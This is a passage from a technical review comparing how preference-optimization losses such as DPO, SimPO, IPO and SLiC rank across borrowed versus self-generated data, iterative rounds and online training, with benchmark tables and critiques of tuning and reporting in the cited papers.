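SimPO comes first and DPO second in every column. The rank correlation between borrowed and self-generated data is 0.97 for Mistral, where KTO and ORPO tie in one column, and exactly 1 for Llama. With five losses, a random order reaches 0.9 or more only one time in 24, so two values this high are unlikely to be luck. Adding the four other losses in the paper lowers the figures to 0.81 and 0.83. (The second could also be 0.88, because two of the paper's tables disagree about three of the Llama scores.)

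Changing the model family affects the ranking of methods more than changing the source of the responses. The correlation between the Mistral and Llama rankings is 0.6 on responses from other sources and 0.67 on self-generated responses, mainly because IPO ranks last on Mistral and third on Llama.

Results on the two kinds of data agree less on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, where their correlation is only 0.2 for the same Mistral models. DPO falls from second to fourth, and ORPO climbs from fourth to second, 0.2 points behind SimPO. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), another of the losses, beats SimPO 22.6% to 21.0%, with answers about 50% longer. Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers because it makes no correction for length.

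### DPO overtakes SimPO in a second comparison

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) repeated this design to test their own loss, POWER, on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, a much smaller dataset with about 7,000 usable pairs. When they trained Llama on UltraFeedback's responses, which came from other models, SimPO led DPO by 24.4% to 22.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 16.4% to 13.3% on Arena-Hard. When they trained the Llama chat model on its own responses to the same prompts, DPO led SimPO by 44.2% to 43.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 38.4% to 26.8% on Arena-Hard.

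The next table gives SimPO's lead over DPO, in percentage points, for both papers. A negative number means that DPO won.

| Experiment | AlpacaEval 2, borrowed | AlpacaEval 2, self-generated | Arena-Hard, borrowed | Arena-Hard, self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral, UltraFeedback | 6.4 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama, UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
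| Rashidinejad and Tian, Llama, UltraFeedback | 1.9 | −1.0 | 3.1 | −11.6 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, Llama, HelpSteer2 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, Mistral, UltraFeedback | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 3.3 | −3.0 |

SimPO's lead shrinks in 11 of the 12 comparisons and grows by only 0.6 points in the other. This consistency is better evidence than any single reversal, although the 12 comparisons are not independent, since both benchmarks score the same trained models.

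Some of the reversals are much stronger evidence than others. Meng and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.4 points for AlpacaEval 2 scores in this range, so DPO's length-controlled leads of 1.0 and 0.3 points are effectively ties. On Arena-Hard, their 95% intervals extend about two points either way, and DPO's 11.6-point lead is far larger than that. The main counter-example is HelpSteer2, where SimPO stays ahead of DPO on both measures with Llama's own responses to the prompts.

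SimPO loses even that lead if the answers are scored without the correction for length. On raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates, SimPO led DPO by three or four points in all four of Rashidinejad and Tian's borrowed settings and trailed by between 0.5 and 7 points in all four self-generated ones. For the full order of five losses, the correlation between borrowed and self-generated data depends heavily on the measure:

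| Experiment | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral, UltraFeedback | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| Meng and colleagues, Llama, UltraFeedback | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Rashidinejad and Tian, Llama, HelpSteer2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

(Rashidinejad and Tian did not test KTO, so SLiC takes its place in their two rows.)

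In the HelpSteer2 row, the five losses finish in exactly the same order on borrowed and self-generated data when scores are corrected for length. Without the correction, IPO goes from last to first and SimPO from first to fourth, although the models and questions are the same. This is partly because scores are closer together when the starting model is strong. SimPO, ORPO and IPO are within 0.3 points of each other on the length-controlled measure, so the perfect correlation is partly luck.

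### Why do the two Llama results disagree?

Both papers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with five samples per prompt at the same temperature. SimPO leads in one paper but is well behind in the other on Arena-Hard.

The labels may well explain why the two studies' results differ. Meng and colleagues first used PairRM, a small ranking model, whereas Rashidinejad and Tian used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model with 8 billion parameters. But Meng and colleagues later relabelled their responses with ArmoRM and retrained with every loss. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores first and Arena-Hard scores second.

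| Model | Meng and colleagues, PairRM | Meng and colleagues, ArmoRM | Rashidinejad and Tian, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before training | 26.0 / 22.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 | 33.4 / 23.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 / 32.6 | 48.2 / 35.2 | 44.2 / 38.4 |
| SimPO | 44.7 / 33.8 | 53.7 / 36.5 | 43.2 / 26.8 |

SimPO led with either labeller, so the switch to ArmoRM can't explain the reversal.

AlpacaEval 2 scores from the two papers are not directly comparable, because the same chat model scored 26.0% in one and 33.4% in the other before preference training. Some of this difference may come from the judge, which Meng and colleagues name as GPT-4 Turbo and Rashidinejad and Tian name as GPT-4. On Arena-Hard, however, the model's scores before preference training were almost the same in both papers. After training, DPO scored 3 points higher in Rashidinejad and Tian's paper than in Meng and colleagues', while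 SimPO scored 10 points lower. Differences between the judges could have contributed, but the main question is why Rashidinejad and Tian's SimPO run was so weak.

Tuning is the likeliest answer. For the ArmoRM run, Meng and colleagues set SimPO's $\beta$ to 10, its margin $\gamma$ to 3 and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to $10^{-6}$. Rashidinejad and Tian searched no learning rate above $5\times10^{-7}$ and no $\gamma$ above 1. That matters a great deal for this model. When Meng and colleagues trained SimPO at several learning rates, they got these results, with GSM8K for mathematics and MMLU for general knowledge:

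| SimPO learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| $4\times10^{-7}$ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

Halving the learning rate lowers SimPO's score by nine points, which puts it below the 48.2% that DPO scored in the same paper. A cap at $5\times10^{-7}$ could therefore have reversed the order by itself, unless the lower rate hurts DPO just as much. At the higher rate, though, SimPO's best chat model lost 21 points on GSM8K. A developer who needs to preserve the model's mathematical ability would choose the lower rate, where SimPO may have no advantage. With Gemma 2 9B, this trade-off largely disappears. SimPO scored between 71.0% and 72.4% at all three learning rates tried, against 67.8% for DPO, and kept its GSM8K score, though the two methods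 were level on Arena-Hard.

How each paper picked its settings may also have affected the results. Rashidinejad and Tian selected the model that most often ranked the preferred response above the rejected one on held-out pairs. Meng and colleagues had found that this accuracy predicts SimPO's win rate poorly. As they raised $\gamma$, the accuracy kept improving, while the win rate rose and then fell.

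Meng and colleagues tried only three values of DPO's $\beta$, from 0.01 to 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best for chat with Llama 8B, and Rashidinejad and Tian searched down to 0.001. The first paper may therefore understate DPO's performance, and the second very probably understates SimPO's.

Each paper also has a method to promote, and Meng and colleagues invented SimPO. Rashidinejad and Tian had no direct stake in whether SimPO or DPO came second to POWER, but they had little reason to get the best results from either. Their paper also contains some copying errors. In a supplementary table, the DPO and SimPO scores in the borrowed UltraFeedback setting are identical to the decimal on seven of eight tests. This doesn't directly affect the chat scores, but it is a reason to want a replication before relying on an 11.6-point gap.

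Three papers by other groups, each promoting a new loss, include SimPO and DPO as baselines. *AlphaPO* (2025) and *AlphaDPO* (2024) both use Meng and colleagues' Instruct settings. With Mistral, SimPO led DPO by 7.8 and 9.9 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard in both papers. With Llama and PairRM labels, SimPO led by 2.9 and 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard it was 1.3 points behind in one paper and 1.4 ahead in the other. *AlphaPO* also has a Llama run with ArmoRM labels, where SimPO led by 4.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO scored 35.4% on Arena-Hard in that run, but the comparison with DPO is unclear because DPO's printed score of 33.4% lies outside its confidence interval of 35.5% to 38.0%.

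*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), which also starts from the Llama chat model, reports that SimPO is 2.2 points ahead of DPO with the length correction and 1.8 points behind without it. These results support Meng and colleagues on the length-controlled measure, but they are less independent than they look because groups that reuse a recipe tend to reuse its settings. For Llama, well-tuned SimPO seems to keep a lead of a few length-controlled points on self-generated data, while the lead it had on Arena-Hard with borrowed data seems to have almost disappeared.

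### IPO's place depends on the dataset

IPO's performance relative to DPO varies even more than SimPO's, but who wrote the responses explains little of that variation. In Rashidinejad and Tian's Llama runs, IPO beat DPO on HelpSteer2 by 1.6 length-controlled points with borrowed responses and 2.1 with self-generated ones. On UltraFeedback, it lost to DPO by 12.0 and 7.6 points, respectively. Someone who saw only the HelpSteer2 result with borrowed responses and the UltraFeedback result with self-generated ones would see a clear rank reversal, and might well attribute it to the change in who wrote the responses.

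One possible cause is repeated training on the same data. Rashidinejad and Tian trained on the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs for up to seven epochs and on UltraFeedback for at most three. IPO's fixed target margin could protect it from overfitting a small dataset, though they did not test this explanation.

The labeller matters to IPO as well. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM's labels with ArmoRM's, every loss improved on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but by very different amounts:

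| Loss | PairRM | ArmoRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 35.6 | 46.8 | 11.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 38.1 | 9.6 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 48.2 | 7.9 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 34.1 | 1.0 |

The order changes only at the bottom, where ORPO passes KTO. On Arena-Hard, IPO passes both DPO and SimPO, beating SimPO by 0.1 points. Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between losses shrink with a strong starting model and better preference data. Differences between the leading losses did shrink on Arena-Hard and on raw win rates, where SimPO and DPO tie at 47.5%. But on the length-controlled measure, SimPO's lead over DPO grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points, and the gap between first and last grew from 16.2 to 19.6. SimPO's answers were about 11% shorter than DPO's, so correcting for length helps it.

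Two groups also ranked IPO and DPO differently in the same setting, using Mistral's self-generated data. Meng and colleagues found IPO 6.5 points behind DPO, while *AlphaDPO* reports it 2.0 points ahead. Most of the difference comes from DPO's score, which was 26.8% in the first paper and 20.3% in the second.

### What three rounds add

Rashidinejad and Tian also moved from single-pass to iterative training. They split the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts and ran three rounds, starting from the Llama chat model. The last row below is their single-pass run on all the prompts.

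| Stage | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | SimPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.4 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Round 1 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 28.7 |
| Round 2 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 37.8 | 28.9 |
| Round 3 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 38.8 | 32.6 |
| Single pass, all prompts | 44.2 | 43.2 | 38.4 | 26.8 |

DPO leads after every round on both measures. By the third round, its length-controlled lead has shrunk to a negligible 0.4 points, but it still leads by 6.2 points on Arena-Hard.

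Round 3 and the single pass used the same prompts in total, so comparing them shows the effect of repetition. On the length-controlled measure, both losses did slightly worse with three rounds. On Arena-Hard, DPO hardly changed, while SimPO gained 5.8 points and closed almost half of its gap to DPO. If SimPO's single-pass run was badly tuned, the fresh data in each round may have partly corrected for that. DPO had already overtaken SimPO once training used the chat model's own responses, so repetition did not cause the reversal.

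The experiment can't show that the authorship of the responses caused the reversal, because the move from the borrowed to the self-generated setting changed two other things. It replaced a starting model that scored 4.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with one that scored 33.4%, and it replaced the dataset's labels with ArmoRM's. Neither paper reports a cleaner test, which would train one chat model twice, on borrowed pairs and on its own, with the same reward model labelling both. A single series of three rounds, with one model and one set of prompts, is also weak evidence about whether repetition would leave other rankings unchanged.

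The full version of POWER-DL, Rashidinejad and Tian's own method, was the only loss that led at every stage on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. They motivate it with the problem of rare comparisons. Suppose a dataset contains many examples of a good response A but compares it only once with a poor response C, whose reward is lower by 1. Under Bradley-Terry, that one label has a 27% chance of favouring C. If it does, DPO, IPO and SimPO all raise C relative to A, without accounting for how little evidence there is. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in a small example of this kind, each of the three falls short of the best policy by more than 0.15, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 10%. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this at any value of $\beta$, because it holds the policy near the reference policy whether or not the data are plentiful.

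POWER uses per-token log-probabilities as SimPO does, but adds a supervised term that trains the policy on the chosen responses. POWER-DL adds dynamic labels, which move towards the model's current preference during training. Pairs that the data cover well change the model before their labels have moved far, while rare pairs lose their influence before they have changed it much.

On this account, POWER-DL should gain most when the responses come from other sources. With Llama on HelpSteer2, it beat DPO by 13.0 length-controlled points on responses from other sources and by 6.3 on self-generated ones. On UltraFeedback, its lead was 4.5 points on responses from other sources and 4.8 on self-generated ones, so it did not shrink as predicted. After three rounds of iterative training, POWER-DL still led DPO by 4.2 points, and by 3.3 on Arena-Hard. Its offline advantage therefore lasted through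 iterative training, but only the researchers who developed the method have run this comparison.

### Other multi-round experiments

Few published experiments train with two standard losses for two or more rounds, and most of those that do use them as baselines for a new method. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) ran DPO and IPO for several rounds on Mistral 7B, alongside its own method, SPPO. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, scores for all three methods fell after the first round. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, DPO scored 7.02, 7.06 and 7.09 in successive rounds, all below the starting model's 7.51.

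DPO can look much better on another test. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.4% to 26.9% and then 30.0% over three rounds. The paper's proposed accelerated variant reached 31.7%. Its lead of 1.8 points is not much more than the usual standard error of a single score.

The round at which an experiment stops can also affect the result. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) proposes a method that uses a DPO-trained model to label new pairs. Length-controlled scores fell in the third round for both this method and its strongest rival, which uses the language model as a judge. Both reused the same prompts in every round, and the paper suggests that new prompts might soften the drop. Rashidinejad and Tian's results fit that suggestion, since neither DPO nor SimPO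 declined when given new prompts in each round.

Repeated SimPO has also worked outside general chat. *SelfCite* (2025) used it to teach a model to cite the passages that support its statements, with 2,000 new examples in each of three rounds. Scores rose in every round, but mostly in the first. Most of the gain also came in the first round of Rashidinejad and Tian's runs, which produced 6.6 of DPO's 9.0 points of length-controlled improvement and 5.5 of SimPO's 8.6. If this pattern holds, later rounds have less room to change how the losses rank, at least on this measure. *SelfCite* used only SimPO in its repeated runs, so they can't test this directly.

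*S-SPPO* (2026) compares a new self-play method with iterative DPO and iterative IPO over three rounds. After each round, it keeps the version that PairRM ranks highest on held-out prompts. The paper uses a shared $\beta$ of 0.001 and presents its settings as a fair comparison of the iterative methods. But Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO's best $\beta$ on chat was three to five times IPO's, so a shared value of 0.001 would suit IPO better than DPO. A poor setting can do more harm over several rounds, because each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

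*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to how a company might retrain a deployed model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model bargained with a fixed opponent in six games, such as selling an item or dividing supplies for a camping trip. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected 400 conversations, retrained the model on them and had it bargain again. KTO was the only standard preference loss tested, so the experiment doesn't rank such losses against each other. KTO beat PPO in all six games and beat GRPO, applied one turn at a time, in three. It did so even though it was trained only on whether the two sides had reached an agreement, while GRPO's reward also reflected how good the deal was.

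## Do the losses keep their order in fully online training?

Three experiments from 2024 used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train models on new responses at every step, rather than in a few rounds. The models were small even for 2024: the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, a 770-million-parameter T5 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. None of the experiments tested KTO or SimPO, so they don't show how the loss that led most of the single-pass comparisons on self-generated data performs in fully online training.

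### Human raters find the same order and smaller gaps

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained PaLM 2-XS to summarise Reddit posts. At each step of an online run, the model wrote two summaries of a post and a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, chose between them. PaLM 2-L judged every pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour one position. The offline runs used an existing dataset of human choices. Human raters then compared summaries from the online and offline versions of each loss and scored them from 1 to 5.

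| Loss | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred | Offline score | Online score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.46 | 3.95 | 0.49 |
| SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.23 | 3.85 | 0.62 |
| IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 2.93 | 3.84 | 0.91 |

The losses rank in the same order by quality score offline and online, so the rank correlation is 1, but the gap between first and last falls from 0.53 points offline to 0.11 online. The preference percentages can't be used to rank the losses, because each one compares a loss's online model with its own offline version. SLiC has the highest percentage even though DPO has the best online model.

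The gaps are small enough that the number of ratings matters. The percentages are consistent with 91 comparisons for DPO, 63 for SLiC and 54 for IPO, or multiples of these. If scores vary by about one point from summary to summary, each average has a standard error between 0.10 and 0.14. DPO's offline lead over IPO is then about three times the standard error of the difference, which is fairly convincing. The online scores are so close that another set of posts could easily have produced a different order. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the gaps shrank than that the order stayed the same.

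Going online also changed the labeller from people to PaLM 2-L. When Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO with smaller labellers, much of its advantage disappeared. As judged by Gemini Pro, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82.1% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L as labeller, 46.7% with the middle-sized version and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. Human raters gave the model trained with PaLM 2-XS labels 3.41, slightly below offline DPO's 3.46. Fresh responses alone were therefore not enough to produce the gain, and the experiment doesn't show whether better labels would also have narrowed the gaps between losses in offline training.

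### IPO wins after a sweep over regularisation

Calandriello and colleagues found a clear online winner. They started from a T5 model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts and trained it online on news articles from a dataset called XSum. A separate preference model with 3 billion parameters labelled the pairs. They tried five regularisation strengths for each loss, saved the model every 2,000 steps and kept the best version, then repeated the winning set-up with three seeds. PaLM 2 judged the results side by side on 2,000 articles per comparison. Each entry below is the share of comparisons that the loss in the row won, averaged over all nine pairings of seeds:

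| | against IPO | against DPO | against SLiC | against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | – | 60.8% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| DPO | 39.2% | – | 49.3% | 72.7% |
| SLiC | 39.2% | 50.7% | – | 72.8% |

The standard deviation across the nine pairings was 3.8 points for IPO against DPO and 2.5 for IPO against SLiC, so IPO's lead is too large to attribute to random seeds. DPO and SLiC performed equally well. The reinforcement-learning baseline was a simple policy gradient with a KL penalty. Calandriello and colleagues also tested their own variant, IPO-MD, which samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of online IPO.

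The regularisation strength, which they call $\tau$, plays the part of $\beta$ in DPO and SLiC, and of $\tau$ in the original IPO formula. At low values DPO and IPO performed almost equally well against the reinforcement-learning baseline. As $\tau$ rose, IPO's score fell much faster. We can see why by working out the margin each loss aims for. The preference model gives a probability $p$ that the first response is better, and training counts the pair in both orders, with weights $p$ and $1-p$. For a single pair, the losses are smallest at

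$$\rho_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \rho_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\frac{2p-1}{2\tau}$$

When $p$ is close to one half, the log-odds are about $2(2p-1)$, so DPO's target margin is four times IPO's at the same $\tau$. IPO therefore stays much closer to the reference policy.

The sweep found its best results at $\tau=1$ for IPO, 5 for DPO and 10 for SLiC. The ratio of five between DPO and IPO is close to the factor of four in the formulas, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found ratios of three to five on offline chat tasks. With these settings, DPO and IPO aim for similar margins on most pairs:

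| Probability that the first response is better | DPO, $\tau=5$ | IPO, $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.49 |

The targets differ much only on near-unanimous pairs, so a difference in overall regularisation probably doesn't explain IPO's lead. IPO's gentler treatment of those pairs might explain it, as might the theoretical link between online IPO and self-play. The grid was also coarse (0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10), and SLiC's best value was the largest tested, so its true optimum may be higher.

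The offline ranking needed to test transfer is missing. The appendix compares online and offline versions of only DPO and IPO, not SLiC, in plots without printed values. The online versions did much better. Calandriello and colleagues say that the set-up strongly favours online training, because the starting model can already write good summaries and so gets useful feedback from its first samples. The result shows that IPO can rank first online, but it doesn't provide a rank correlation between offline and online performance.

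### Negative on every task, positive on average

Xu and colleagues ran the most complete test. In their experiment the offline runs also use the starting model's own responses, and one reward model labels the pairs in both regimes, so the main thing that changes is how recently the model wrote the data. They trained every loss on three tasks. On summarisation, IPO went from last to first, as the opening comparison showed. Helpfulness and harmlessness complete the picture:

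| Task | Offline order | On-policy order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | SLiC 74.0, DPO 72.0, IPO 68.5 | IPO 83.7, SLiC 82.6, DPO 77.2 | −0.5 |
| Helpfulness | SLiC 83.6, DPO 82.2, IPO 81.6 | IPO 94.5, DPO 90.6, SLiC 90.3 | −1 |
| Harmlessness | IPO and SLiC 90.1, DPO 77.5 | DPO 96.9, SLiC 95.0, IPO 94.5 | −0.87 |
| Average | SLiC 82.6, IPO 80.1, DPO 77.2 | IPO 90.9, SLiC 89.3, DPO 88.3 | +0.5 |

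On summarisation, the squared rank differences sum to 6, and $1-6\times6/24=-0.5$. On the average they sum to 2, which gives +0.5.

The correlation is negative on each of the three tasks but positive for the task average, because DPO comes last on average in both regimes. Different tasks lower its average in each regime. Offline, it is more than 12 points behind on harmlessness. On-policy, it leads on harmlessness but falls behind on summarisation. An average over tasks can therefore suggest that a ranking carries over when it doesn't on any single task.

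### One bad run can reverse a ranking

The individual runs make all of these correlations look less solid. The table gives the score of every run:

| Task and seed | DPO, offline | IPO, offline | SLiC, offline | DPO, on-policy | IPO, on-policy | SLiC, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, seed 1 | 68.9 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Summarisation, seed 2 | 72.3 | 75.5 | 73.6 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 81.4 |
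| Summarisation, seed 3 | 74.8 | 62.7 | 74.4 | 76.6 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Helpfulness, seed 1 | 84.8 | 87.0 | 83.0 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 89.4 |
| Helpfulness, seed 2 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| Helpfulness, seed 3 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 92.4 |
| Harmlessness, seed 1 | 78.4 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Harmlessness, seed 2 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
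| Harmlessness, seed 3 | 77.9 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 97.7 | 90.8 | 94.0 |

On offline summarisation, SLiC wins with the first seed, IPO with the second and DPO with the third. Only the second seed gives the same order as on-policy training, which is IPO, SLiC, DPO. The on-policy scores vary far less between seeds, and DPO comes last on-policy with every seed, by at least 3.9 points.

The most striking case is helpfulness, where IPO is the best offline loss with two of the three seeds. With the third it scores 66.8%, barely above the 66.2% of the model before preference training, and this one run lowers its average to last place. If we compare medians instead of averages, the order is IPO, DPO, SLiC in both offline and online training, and the rank correlation between the two changes from −1 to +1.

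So the data support the claim that IPO gained more than DPO from online training on summarisation, but they don't establish that IPO is worse than DPO offline. Comparing on-policy and offline scores for the same seed, IPO's smallest gain is 9.1 points and DPO's largest is 8.7. Guo and colleagues' human ratings on the same kind of task put the gains in the same order, with IPO first, then SLiC, then DPO. Some of this agreement may be regression to the mean, because a loss that scored low by chance offline will seem to gain more when retrained in any regime.

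Offline IPO also varied far more across seeds than on-policy IPO did on summarisation and helpfulness. Lower variation might itself be a benefit of fresh data, though three runs are too few to measure it well.

The individual runs strengthen the suspicion of a copying error in the offline harmlessness scores. IPO and SLiC have identical harmlessness scores on all three seeds, while their offline scores differ on every seed of the other two tasks. The table doesn't show which loss has the wrong scores. SLiC leads IPO by 2.5 points on the offline average, so if SLiC's true harmlessness score were more than 7.5 points lower than reported, IPO would move ahead, and the offline and on-policy averages would rank the losses in the same order.

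### Do the gaps between losses shrink?

Xu and colleagues tested both ordinary on-policy training and a modified version they call BPO. Ordinary online DPO, IPO and SLiC compare the policy with a fixed reference throughout training. BPO resets the reference to the behaviour policy, the model that wrote the current responses. In the fully on-policy version, this happens at every step, so each update starts from a margin of zero. At that margin, the three losses push the policy in the same direction and differ only in strength.

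The table gives the distance in percentage points between the best and worst of the three losses:

| Task | Offline | On-policy, fixed reference | On-policy, reference reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Helpfulness | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Harmlessness | 12.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Average of the three tasks | 5.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

(The last row is the gap between the losses' average scores, not the average of the gaps above it.)

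With a fixed reference, online training increased the gap between losses on summarisation and helpfulness. Averaged over these two tasks, the gap grew from about 3.8 points offline to 5.2 on-policy, then fell to about 1.5 when the reference was reset. Across all three tasks, the average gap halved with online training and nearly disappeared with the reset, but the halving was due only to harmlessness, the task with the duplicated scores.

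The 1.5-point figure for summarisation probably overstates the remaining gap. The paper's main results list SLiC at 90.1% with the reset, but SLiC's three separate runs average 89.3%, and the reported overall mean fits the lower figure. If 89.3% is correct, the gap is 0.9 points and DPO ranks first instead of SLiC.

A ceiling on the scores also makes gaps look smaller. Once every loss beats the reference text about 95% of the time, none can score much higher than the others, so it helps to compare failure rates instead. On harmlessness, the worst loss failed 2.3 times as often as the best in offline training and 1.8 times as often in on-policy training. That is a much smaller change than the drop in the win-rate gap from 12.6 to 2.4 points suggests. On helpfulness, the failure ratio rose from 1.1 offline to 1.8 on-policy.

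Two models can both score near the 100% ceiling against human-written text and still differ widely when compared directly. On harmlessness, DPO with the reset beat the human-written text 97.7% of the time, and ordinary on-policy DPO beat it 96.9% of the time. When the reward model compared the two models' answers with each other, the version with the reset won 79.9% of the time. A fair test of whether the losses converge would therefore compare them head to head, as Calandriello and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues published direct comparisons only for the DPO versions.

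Resetting the reference improved DPO more than changing the loss did. On summarisation, the reset raised DPO's on-policy score by 12.3 points, from 77.2% to 89.5%, whereas switching from DPO to IPO with a fixed reference raised it by 6.5 points. To check that the benefit didn't simply come from having a better reference, Xu and colleagues gave ordinary on-policy DPO a fixed reference already trained to 91.5% on summarisation. This version still did worse than DPO with the reset.

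The reset made training less stable, and with one set of LoRA weights, performance collapsed early in the run. All the main experiments, including the ordinary baselines, therefore trained five sets and merged them. The runs also used the same reward model for labelling and scoring, so they measure how well each loss does on that model's scores, which may not match human preferences.

### A newer experiment finds a different online order

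If online training favoured one loss, later studies should find the same winner. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, ran online DPO, IPO and SLiC as baselines for their own method. They trained Qwen2-7B, larger than any of the three 2024 models whose size is known, with labels from a 72-billion-parameter version. Each batch of fresh responses served four updates, so the data were very slightly stale. GPT-4 Turbo compared the best saved version of each model with the reference model on 1,000 prompts, and the scores below average three seeds:

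| Loss | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, online | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| SLiC, online | 78.3% | 90.9% | 84.0% |
| IPO, online | 76.3% | 79.7% | 84.9% |
| DPO, offline | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |

IPO ranks last on two tasks and first on harmlessness. On helpfulness, it scores 11 points below SLiC and also below offline DPO. Answer length doesn't explain this, since the models trained with each of the three online losses gave answers of about 650 to 670 characters on that task. DPO was the only loss that He et al. also ran offline, so the experiment tests how the losses rank online but not whether an offline ranking transfers.

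The strength of regularisation differs enormously between the four studies, as this comparison of their $\beta$ values shows:

| Experiment | DPO | IPO | SLiC | IPO's target margin | Margin at which SLiC stops pushing | IPO's online place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 500 | Last, by 0.01 points on a 5-point scale |
| Calandriello and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | First |
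| Xu and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | First on average |
| He and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 5 | 500 | Last on average |

The target margins assume that every study used IPO's original formula and that the labels are certain. SLiC's stopping point ranges from 0.1 to 500, so the loss goes flat almost at once in one experiment and probably never does in two others. In practice, these are hardly the same method. He et al. kept Guo et al.'s values for DPO and SLiC but cut IPO's to a tenth, which could have put IPO at a disadvantage.

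That possibility has some theoretical support. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that online IPO converges if the regularisation is strong enough relative to certain properties of the model, and warn that training may become unstable when it is weaker. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for a real language model. Weak regularisation can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues also used a regularisation strength of 0.1 for IPO, which came first. Their model, learning rate, labeller and judge all differed from He and colleagues'.

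Because these results disagree, an offline ranking that perfectly predicted Calandriello and colleagues' result would be wrong about IPO in He and colleagues' experiment. To separate the effect of online training from that of tuning, a study would need to tune each loss separately in both regimes and run enough seeds to establish both the offline and online orders. More recent work doesn't necessarily do this. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), for instance, uses online DPO throughout and varies the judge and the method of choosing pairs.

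## How fresh must the data be, and do methods differ in tolerating stale data?

Fully online training wastes hardware because the processors that generate responses and those that update the model sit idle while waiting for each other. A developer can keep both busy by generating responses with an older copy of the model, but then the data are stale. How often the data are refreshed can vary widely between fully online training and a fixed dataset. If two methods tolerate stale data differently, their ranking may depend on the refresh rate.

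### Fresher samples close DPO's gap to GRPO

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the sampling model received the latest weights, copying them every $s$ updates. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the starting model generates all the responses. They ran GRPO only at $s=1$ because they considered the theory behind its use on stale samples unclear.

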